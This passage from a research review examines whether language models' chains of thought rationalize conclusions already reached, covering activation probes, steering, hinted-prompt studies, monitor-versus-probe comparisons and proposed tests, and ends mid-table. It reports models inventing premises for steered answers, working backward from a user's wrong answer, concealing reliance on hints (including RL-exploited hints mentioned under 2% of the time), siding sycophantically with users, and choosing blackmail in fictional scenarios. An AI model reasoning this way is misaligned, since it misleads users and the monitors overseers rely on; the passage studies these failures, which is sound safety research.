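Reasoning written after the answer is settled may also be useful. In a discussion of the forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a contributor points out that checking a hunch can be useful even if it rarely changes the answer. For example, it can be worthwhile for an accountant to add up a column twice, even though the total is usually the same.

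### Steering a decision

Neither of these studies shows whether the early signal causes the final answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by changing the signal. They studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool, such as a weather service, in response to user requests from two test sets, When2Call and BFCL.

Before a model had written any reasoning, probes could predict whether it would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test set. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a tool call than to one without, so 0.5 is chance.

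The researchers then averaged the activations for cases with a tool call, subtracted the average for cases without one, and used the difference to steer the models. They report that the steering flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test set. The table gives the rates at the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on.

| Model and test set | Flipped when steered away from a tool call | Flipped when steered toward a tool call |
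|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a pattern from an unrelated task flipped no decisions.

The models often justified the new decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other models judged how the reasoning had changed, and they agreed on 161 cases where steering had added a tool call. In 156 of these, the steered model either invented support for the call or dismissed an obstacle to it. But when steering had removed a tool call, the model invented support in only 4 of 88 cases, and more often hesitated at length or wavered. A model usually has to invent something to call an unsuitable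 tool, but it can decline to call one by asking for more information. The judges knew which response the researchers had steered, which may have made them more likely to see rationalization.

A larger problem is that the researchers applied the steering throughout the reasoning, not just before it. The flips show that this pattern affects the decision, but not that the decision was already settled when the reasoning began. The strongest push toward a tool call flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on When2Call with reasoning on and only 29% with it off. If the reasoning had no effect on the decision, switching it on should not have made the model easier to steer. Applying the pattern only before the reasoning would be a better test.

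In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered five older models in the same way throughout their reasoning and flipped more than half of their answers. The models sometimes invented false premises to support the new answer. In other responses, they stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Steering had little success in a model trained specifically to reason. The paper's probes also worked least well on logic problems, where reasoning improved accuracy most.

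### Working backward from a suggested answer

Anthropic's hinted math problem gives more direct evidence that an answer can shape the reasons for it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model could not compute this cosine directly, so it worked out what the cosine would have to be for the user to be right:

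4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

It then gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The true cosine is about 0.755, so the product is about 3.8.

Anthropic's researchers found this by tracing which components inside the model contributed to the 0.8. Suppressing the components for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 moved the model away from that value. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root, and its result stayed the same whatever the user suggested.

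The model derived the 0.8 from the user's answer, which it was supposed to be checking, so the multiplication only looks like an independent check. The tracing did not reveal why the model relied on that answer.

### An early reading may not be a decision

A probe trained to find the final answer may instead detect what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, using responses in which Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate but later reached the right answer. Just before the model first mentioned the wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. A probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next mention, so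 this problem doesn't affect every study equally.

A model's forced answer can also be correct before reasoning begins but wrong partway through. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had versions of Olmo-3-7B add four- and six-digit numbers. The models could often give the correct sum before reasoning, but became much less accurate when interrupted partway, and recovered near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of responses had reached a correct answer that remained correct from then on. The models may still have had the answer when interrupted, since stopping a model in the middle of a sum can make it report a partial result.

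Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. It recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, which would leave the car at home. Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read the decision just before Qwen3-8B stated it. In five of six responses that correctly recommended driving, the second model still read the decision as "walk". Either Qwen3-8B's decision changed at the last moment or the second model was picking up something other than that decision.

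### Early can be honest, and late can be slanted

Even an answer that really is settled early may be well founded. Someone asked for the capital of France knows the answer at once and can then give good reasons for it. DeepSeek-R1 probably recognized the meaning of "New World Order" in the same way. If the evidence in the question and the model's knowledge determined the answer, the conclusion isn't biased, though the later text may be unnecessary.

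The opposite case is harder to detect. In the work behind the nudged reasoning post, researchers gave R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a Stanford professor favored a particular wrong answer. They took responses that followed the hint without mentioning it and copied the first few sentences of reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model generally gave the hinted answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes this method for 40 questions, with 100 new continuations generated from each point where the copied reasoning stopped.

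The hint seems to have slightly changed many small choices, such as which facts the model brought up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer starts with a 10% chance and each sentence multiplies its odds by 1.22. The chance would rise to 45% after ten sentences and 86% after 20. Forced answering would show a decision that formed late and depended on the reasoning, even though the hint had slanted every sentence. A history of reward could slant reasoning in the same gradual way.

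*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) checks that models are not just performing their reasoning by testing whether the probability of the answer rises during the reasoning. It does in nearly all the models tested. This is a reasonable test of whether the text affects the answer, but slanted reasoning would also pass it.

### What timing needs alongside it

An early answer is evidence of rationalization only if something other than the model's stated reasons fixed it. Researchers can check this by giving the same questions to copies of a model trained toward opposite choices, like Howe and Carroll's. If the copies' early answers differ, the evidence alone did not determine them. Hints, including those in Mirtaheri and Belkin's work on probes that detect hint-driven answers, are less suitable because a hint can itself be evidence.

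Researchers also need to change a decisive fact and see whether the answer changes. A model that keeps its conclusion may be rationalizing, or it may have failed to see why the fact matters. Qwen3-8B kept recommending walking to the car wash even when told that the car was in the user's driveway. Nothing suggests that anything but the short distance led it to recommend walking, so this looks more like an error than rationalization.

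The remaining check is to keep the evidence the same, change which conclusion is favored, and compare the reasons the model gives. If the stated facts or intermediate steps change to fit the favored conclusion, the model is constructing them to support it. Claude's invented cosine value meets this test. The comparison can also expose slant in an answer that forms late, which a check based on timing would miss.

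## Can monitors and probes tell rationalization from reasoning?

Researchers can expose slant by changing which conclusion a model favors and comparing the reasons it gives, but this takes at least two responses. A monitor or probe in everyday use has to judge one response at a time. To measure how well it does this, researchers need responses for which they already know whether a factor the response doesn't mention changed the answer.

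### Asking the same question twice

Researchers usually get such responses with the paired-prompt method. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one option. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint influenced its answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted cues such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. The cues systematically changed models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

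In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues applied the method to models trained to reason at length. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. RL that rewarded outcomes only modestly increased how often models disclosed hints before the gains leveled off. When RL taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

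Young concludes that outcome-based training "actively decouples behavior from stated reasoning", but the figures support a weaker claim. A reward that doesn't depend on mentioning the hint does little to teach the model to mention it, so the disclosure rate can stay low even if training hasn't taught the model to hide anything.

In his own experiment, Young gave 12 open models 498 questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%.

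| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data listed this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gave this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

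The phrase search counted any reasoning that named the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can easily mention the professor without relying on that opinion. Young says the models' rankings are stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one and seventh by the other. His figure for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is also almost twice Chen's, a difference he attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A disclosure rate therefore depends heavily on the test and isn't a fixed property of a model.

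What a monitor can detect also depends on which part of the response it reads. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Final answers leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it mentions a hint, so this gap may not be the suppression that Young describes.

### Does omitting the hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

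Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can leave out a hint and still report much of what produced the answer. They tested this by splitting the hint's effect in two. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading a particular prompt and a particular chain of thought. Then

direct effect = *p*(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − *p*(plain prompt, original reasoning),

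indirect effect = *p*(plain prompt, hinted reasoning) − *p*(plain prompt, original reasoning).

The model wrote the original reasoning without the hint, and the hinted reasoning with the hint but without mentioning it. If the reasoning had no effect on the answer, the indirect effect would be zero. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, it was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. When hidden data revealed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, and Zaman and Srivastava think such hints encourage post-hoc rationalization.

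An indirect effect is consistent with motivated reasoning, in which the hint shapes the reasoning and the reasoning then shapes the answer. But it can also arise simply because the chain of thought states an answer. Text ending in "so the answer is B" will make B more likely even if the model's answer was already set before it wrote anything. Removing such statements before running the test would make it more convincing.

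Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses per question. Gemma-3-4b had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 responses, which they take as a sign that single responses are incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its responses would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16, and a monitor reading one response would still miss the influence 87% of the time. When they checked the mentions that their automatic judge had counted, only 36% were genuine.

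*Thought Branches*, the study of nudged reasoning discussed in the previous section, also found that hints change how models reason. The word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. A monitor reading one response can't tell whether the model would have reconsidered without the hint.

### Predicting the switch from activations

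Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether a model's activations reveal the influence of a hint that its text doesn't mention. They used Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already placed in the model's own turn, or markup labeling an option as correct. For each question, they wrote one prompt hinting at each option, then sorted the responses by comparing them with the model's answer without a hint.

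The table uses the science question that Qwen answered with A until markup labeled B as correct. The first row shows what happened, and the others show how the researchers would classify other possible responses.

| Answer without a hint | Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Motivated |
| A | C | A | Resistant |
| A | A | A | Aligned |

In the first and last rows, the model gives the hinted answer, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the hint mattered. This makes motivated and aligned responses the hardest pair to tell apart.

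The probe takes the activations at one point in the text, a list of thousands of numbers, and compares them with the activations from labeled training examples. Its score for a new response *x* is a weighted sum of similarities:

score(*x*) = Σ αᵢ × similarity(*x*, *x*ᵢ).

Here *x*ᵢ is a training example and αᵢ is a weight learned from the labels. The training procedure then finds which directions in the activations most affect the probe's score, counts those directions more heavily when measuring similarity, and refits the weights αᵢ. It repeats this ten times. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested each probe on questions not used in its training. For the expert and markup hints, they also removed responses that contained words such as "expert" or "hint".

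Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes separated motivated responses from aligned and resistant ones with an AUC of 65% to 82%, where 50% is chance. AUC is another name for the AUROC used in the timing studies.

The probe's AUC of 80% is well above chance, but it would still produce many false alarms. If 10% of responses are motivated, a probe with this AUC might catch 64% of them while also flagging 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 responses, it would flag 64 motivated ones and 180 others, so about three in four alarms would be false.

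### The probe against the monitor

Mirtaheri and Belkin compared their probes with a monitor, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The monitor read the hinted prompt, a description of the hint, the full reasoning and the answer, then judged whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. On the harder task of separating motivated from aligned responses, a probe applied before the reasoning did about as well as the monitor did with the full text. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than the monitor, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and slightly for Llama. On the science question, the monitor missed the hint's influence, but the probe gave the response a score of 0.954.

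The comparison favors the probe in two ways. The probe was trained on thousands of labeled responses to the same kind of hint, while the monitor was given only instructions. The comparison also excludes responses that mention the hint, which are the cases where reading the text helps most. The result shows that activations contain information a small monitor doesn't extract from the text. A larger monitor, or one trained on the same labels, might narrow the gap.

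Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had pointed to. When Qwen answered general knowledge questions with an expert hint, probe accuracy in one layer was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

This U-shaped pattern comes from one model, one set of questions and one kind of hint. The network could still have had access to the hint during the dip, because it can draw on activations from the prompt while its current ones represent something else. The rise doesn't show that the hint determined the answer, because probes could usually recover the hinted option at the end even when the model had rejected it.

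### What else could the probe be reading?

A model that is unsure of its answer is easier to sway, so the early probe may only be detecting uncertainty. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the model's initial belief was weak.

An invented example shows how far uncertainty alone could go. Suppose a model is unsure about half of a set of four-option questions. When a hint contradicts its own answer, it follows the hint 60% of the time if it is unsure and 10% of the time if it is sure. Then 85.7% of motivated responses come from questions where it is unsure, compared with 37.3% of all other responses. A probe that could detect only whether the model was unsure would have an AUC of

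0.5 + (0.857 − 0.373) / 2 = 0.742.

That is in the middle of the range Mirtaheri and Belkin report. The same probe would reach 68% at separating motivated from aligned responses, without detecting how the model treats the hint. Comparing motivated and resistant responses to questions where the model was equally confident would help rule this out.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran each prompt once, always taking the most likely next token. When two options are nearly tied, any change to the prompt could change the answer, and the response would be labeled motivated if the new answer happened to match the hint. This probably doesn't explain most of the cases, because accidental switches would often be to options the hint didn't mention, and the researchers found that those were uncommon. But many of the near-ties could still be mislabeled, and those are the cases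 where a probe's accuracy matters most.

Unlike a preference that comes from training, a hint is text that the model has just read, and it may also be evidence. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model, set of questions and kind of hint, and their results don't show that a probe trained on expert hints would detect that a model had been rewarded for answering B. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, an earlier study of a single Qwen model, also relied on hints.

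Paired prompts can also test for rationalization without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compared models' answers to logically opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't be following one consistent rule. The paper interprets many such contradictions as rationalization of an existing bias, but acknowledges that a model may also recall different facts for each question. Such a bias is closer to a trained preference than a hint is, but the probe studies did not use these cases.

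### Can activations reveal causes that nobody planted?

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested more general tools on behavior that arose without a planted cue. They ran models on prompts mostly from real conversations, and had another model look for odd behavior and edit the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave a wrong description of what a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` returns in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names had misled it, because when the investigating model renamed them `a` and `b`, the error appeared in one of 30.

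Claude Opus 4.8 then read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behavior. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools that interpret activations, including the natural language autoencoder that Anthropic used on Mythos 5. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two main models tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

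The tools' output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the resulting behavior, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behavior, the autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit causal link in only 0.6% of cases. This is compatible with Mirtaheri and Belkin's findings, because their probes learned from labeled examples to answer one narrow question. But it suggests that investigators should not expect a general tool to reveal why a model reached its conclusion.

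The labels in this study are more reliable than those from single runs because Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having an effect only if it changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none only if the change was at most 15. But they mostly tested models that were not writing a chain of thought, and few of the behaviors involved defending a favored conclusion. Similar tools have helped investigators find habits that researchers had deliberately trained into models, because the habit shows up as a concept that the prompt doesn't contain. These tools might also reveal a preference acquired through reward, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this.

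The researchers also trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behavior. The models' predictions improved considerably, even on hints, which their training had not included. But Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each other's behavior as well as their own when trained on the same data. Their self-predictions therefore do not count as self-awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, which requires a self-report to be more accurate than an observer's guess.

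### Comparing the decision with the report

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a sign that a self-report comes from the same process as the decision it describes. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine suits Gregor Samsa. Each character had random hidden weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The model saw only which option was right. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

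Because the weights were random, the model could not guess the right explanation from common sense, whereas this was possible in Nisbett and Wilson's studies. The researchers worked out the model's actual weights from its choices and compared them with the weights it reported.

| Training steps | Correlation of the model's choices with the hidden weights | Correlation of its reports with its choices |
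|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The reports became much more accurate, although the researchers never trained the model to give them. Atkinson and colleagues then gave each of these two versions a small add-on, called an adapter, that taught it the preferences of one new character. They repeated this with other characters and kept the 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later version reported accurately.

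To compare the two processes, they gradually switched each adapter on and calculated how much each of its parts contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once for decisions and once for reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were, on a scale where 1 means the patterns match and 0 means they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. In a follow-up test, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share.

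This method doesn't require anyone to understand the report or check whether it is true. However, the two groups' scores overlap, so a single model's low score is weak evidence about whether its reports are accurate. All the accurate models also came from the later version and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so the difference in scores could reflect some other effect of longer training. Across 100 characters within the earlier version, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.20, barely distinguishable from zero.

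These preferences came from training, so the experiment is more relevant to reward-trained models than experiments that use hints. But the model chose between A and B without writing out its reasoning, so it had no arguments to distort. The method may help distinguish confabulation from accurate self-report, but it can't show whether a model weighed evidence fairly.

### Using text and activations together

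A chain of thought can prove that something is wrong, for example when it contains a false step or an explicit argument for ignoring a rule. The absence of such signs doesn't rule out a problem, because models often omit what influenced them and persuasive reasoning can mislead the monitor. Activations can reveal information that the text leaves out, and a trained probe can flag responses for closer review. But finding a hint represented in the activations doesn't show that the model relied on it, and a model that did rely on it may still have treated the other evidence fairly.

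Claude's invented cosine value shows why it helps to combine reading a model's text with tracing its computation. The text provided the false step to trace, and without the tracing and the changed prompts, the mistake might have passed for bad arithmetic.

Developers could approximate this at scale by using a probe to flag responses, then rerunning the flagged prompts many times without the suspected cue. Rerunning would show whether the cue mattered, so the probe would only need to narrow the search. This works only when the cue is in the prompt, because deleting a sentence from the prompt won't remove a preference that training put in the model's weights.

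## What tests for rationalization do the human experiments suggest?

Many of the human experiments change one thing that should make no difference to an honest reasoner, such as which side someone has to argue for or which photograph they are holding. This is easier with language models, because a researcher can copy a model, edit its record of what it did, and rerun it as often as needed. The seven tests below are this reference's own proposal. Researchers have run parts of most of them, but nobody appears to have run all seven on one model.

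### 1. Swap the recorded choice

In the face experiment, people explained choices they had not made. To repeat it with a model, a researcher would let the model choose between two options, edit its turn to record the other option, and ask for its reasons. One version would keep the model's original reasoning, which contradicts the edited choice, in the transcript, and another would remove it. The researcher would measure how often the model objects to the edited choice and how often it gives reasons that fit only that choice.

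Wu ran part of this test by having the user misstate the model's choice. In control conversations, the user described the choice correctly in the same wording, which shows how often a model changes its answer merely because someone asks again. Models accepted the false account more readily when their original preference was weak, so researchers should also measure how consistently a model makes its choice before swapping it.

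Choice blindness doesn't require a motive. To test for a motive, researchers could reward a model for choosing one option, then alter the record of its choices, sometimes toward that option and sometimes away from it. A motivated model should defend swaps toward the rewarded option and object to swaps away from it. But any model with a stable preference could reasonably dispute a record that contradicts it, so a fair comparison would include a model that prefers the same option just as consistently because the facts support it.

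A model that accepts a swap may be relying on the transcript, which is normally accurate, or deferring to the user. It may also favor whatever appears to be its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that many models gave work higher scores when it was labeled as their own and lower scores when it was labeled as someone else's, regardless of who had produced it. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that models stuck to a visible answer only when it was presented as their own. Repeating the swap with the choice attributed to another model would show how much a model's acceptance depends on the choice being presented as its own.

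### 2. Have fresh copies judge each piece of evidence

In the admissions experiments by Norton and colleagues, participants gave a qualification more weight when their preferred candidate had it. Someone who rated the qualification without knowing which candidate had it could not have made that mistake. To test a model, a researcher would show each piece of evidence, but not the decision, to a fresh copy of the model, ask what the evidence indicates, and measure how much the copies' answers differ from the original model's.

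Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5 and found a large gap. The copies may simply have lacked context that legitimately changes what the evidence means. To check this, other copies should see the same background in a transcript that doesn't commit to a conclusion. The original and the copies should also answer the same question, because Anthropic found that models often answered "What's going on?" differently from a direct question about the internet.

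Tests for rationalization need to control for transcript length. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models a search tool and a question about a fictional world. Some runs started with a record of ten unproductive search steps, some with a record of similar length containing ten neutral steps, and some with no record. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next later switched to a productive strategy in 100% of runs with no record, 87% with the neutral record, and 23.5% with the unproductive one. Most of the drop came from what the record contained, but 13 percentage points came from having a record at all. Describing the same steps as the model's own work or another assistant's made no detectable difference in any model, so ownership doesn't matter in every task.

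### Letting a model consult a blinded copy

A model can also check itself against a fresh copy. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 could disregard information that should not affect a decision, and whether consulting a copy that never had the information worked better.

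They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each had eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and a blind version that mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance between the models' answers and their blind answers, in log-odds of "yes". A distance of 1.34 means the odds changed by a factor of about 4, and a distance of 3.85 by a factor of about 47.

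| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, placed later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, even though the instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups. With the redacted version, no significant difference remained. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 originally favored men slightly, then favored women by a larger margin when instructed to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

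Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves and reading the answer. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used it. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its questions, but when told to ignore them, it left a gendered pronoun in 33% of its questions, and Qwen left one in 78%.

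The researchers therefore wrote properly redacted questions themselves and supplied the copy's answers as if the model had asked for them. Both models nearly always adopted these answers. Their decisions were closer to the blind ones than they were without the intervention, and no significant bias toward any group remained.

In a second experiment, the models took sides in 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing dishes. Every prompt contained both people's accounts, and the researchers varied which one was the user's. This shifted the log-odds toward the user by 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it side against the user. Showing the models a blind copy's verdict greatly reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Qwen accepted the verdict 94% of the time when it favored the user and 89% when it didn't, and GPT-4.1 accepted it 83%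 and 76% of the time.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". The models favored the user even when shown an unbiased verdict, but that doesn't show they knew they were biased. A reasoner who sincerely but wrongly found the user's case stronger would also be more likely to reject a verdict against the user. The models also gave only one-word answers, so the study can't show how the verdict would have affected written reasoning.

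Blinding also can't remove a preference that training put in the weights. If a model has learned from reward to favor risky options, its copies will favor them too whenever they can identify the risky option. Detecting such a preference requires copies with different training.

### 3. Push copies toward opposite conclusions

In the debating experiments, researchers assigned people a side at random, and people's beliefs moved toward that side. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by rewarding some copies for one conclusion and other copies for the opposite one. They would then show every copy the same evidence and ask how strongly it supports the first conclusion, on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

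The first measure is the gap between the two groups' average ratings. But training could also produce a gap by making one group rate everything more generously, so the same copies should rate the evidence again with the options disguised. The numbers below are invented.

| | Copies rewarded for risky choices | Copies rewarded for safe choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies can tell which option the evidence supports | +0.40 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
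| Options disguised | +0.18 | +0.13 | 0.05 |

The gap due to the favored conclusion is

0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45.

One group moved up by 0.22 and the other down by 0.23, so both contribute about equally to the 0.45 difference. If each average came from 100 independent ratings with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of that difference would be 0.10, and chance would be unlikely to explain it. However, 100 ratings from a single trained copy would not show how much the result depends on that training run, so each group needs several separately trained copies.

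Reward may have changed the copies' prior beliefs, in which case they could disagree honestly, like Ana and Ben. For example, a copy rewarded for risky choices may have learned that risky choices usually turn out well. Researchers could reduce this problem by also asking the copies how probable the evidence would be if each conclusion were true.

Howe and Carroll trained models toward opposite choices and measured whether the models followed a constitution. They did not compare how the models interpreted the same evidence, which would be a natural next step.

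Instructing copies to favor a conclusion would take fewer resources than training them, but would be less reliable. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models materials from four studies of political opinion. One study had strengthened people's loyalty to their party by telling them they would have to justify their party affiliation. The models' opinions did not consistently follow the human pattern. The highest correlation for any model in any study was 0.53, and many comparisons were impossible because models declined to answer too often.

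Pate and colleagues conclude that models may not imitate human motivated reasoning. But some of their prompts may not have given the model a favored conclusion, because a model without a political party has no affiliation to justify. Assigning a role can also have unpredictable effects. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models that divided resources while playing one of the recipients favored themselves in some cases and sacrificed their own share in others. Researchers should therefore first confirm that their instructions make the model favor the intended conclusion.

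### 4. Reveal the incentive early or late

The lawsuit experiment couldn't show whether people became biased while reading the case file or while judging it. With models, researchers can separate these steps by having one copy summarize the evidence and another decide from the summary, and varying whether each copy is told which conclusion earns the reward. The bias arose during reading if the verdict depends on what the first copy was told, and during judgment if it depends on what the second was told.

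Experimenters cannot reveal a trained preference late, because it is already in the weights. Instead, an untrained copy could write the summary for a trained copy to judge, and vice versa.

The control would be a message of the same length that describes the reward without saying which conclusion earns it. But a copy that knows the conclusion may write a different summary just because it knows better what is relevant. The order of the evidence can also matter. Nine of ten models gave a wrong answer 8 to 66 percentage points more often when Xiao and Yu listed the document supporting it first in the search results, instead of the document supporting the right answer. The models had no reason to prefer the wrong answer, so researchers should randomize the order.

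Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, come closest to testing where the bias enters. They studied judges, models that decide whether another model completed a task and can run code or query databases to check. They gave the judges a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's own. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then overrode it, so the error entered at the verdict rather than in the reading of the evidence.

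Brown and colleagues attribute this to "motivated deference". But an expert's opinion is normally evidence, so the judges may have given it too much weight without favoring either verdict. Telling the judges which verdict earns a reward, and nothing about the quality of the work, would test motive better.

### 5. Refute the stated reason

In Haidt's interviews, many people still said that Julie and Mark had done wrong after giving up their reasons. A researcher could test a model the same way by identifying its stated reason, adding a fact that makes the reason false, and rerunning the model. The researcher would then measure how often the model keeps its conclusion and whether it offers a new reason. As a control, some reruns should instead include a fact of the same length that doesn't affect the reason.

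A model may keep its conclusion after one reason is refuted because it has other good reasons, as many of Haidt's participants apparently did. If a model rejects a builder for being slow and expensive, evidence that the builder is fast need not change its conclusion. Researchers should therefore refute the reasons together as well as separately, and repeat the test on a copy that doesn't favor the conclusion.

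Researchers can also remove a reason from the model's own text. *Thought Branches* reports that inserting or editing sentences by hand had small and unstable effects compared with letting the model write the replacements. The model may also repeat a deleted reason later, so the researchers kept resampling until the reason no longer came back. When they applied this method to fictional blackmail scenarios, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail, although a reader could easily have taken them for the motive. The result casts doubt on self-preservation as the motive but doesn't identify the real one.

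### 6. Compare how the model checks welcome and unwelcome evidence

Ditto and Lopez found that people took longer to accept bad news about their health. Researchers could run a similar test on a model that can search or run code by giving it results that support or undermine its favored conclusion and recording what it checks before accepting them. In the human experiment, the bad news was also surprising, so the control should be an equally surprising result that has no bearing on the favored conclusion.

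Xiao and Yu ran a related test. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and added, "I'm not sure — can you check?" The table shows how this changed the results for four of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Found evidence for the right answer | Opened that evidence | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −55.5 | −55.0 | −43.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −9.5 | −32.5 | −34.0 |
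| GLM-5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −21.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 |

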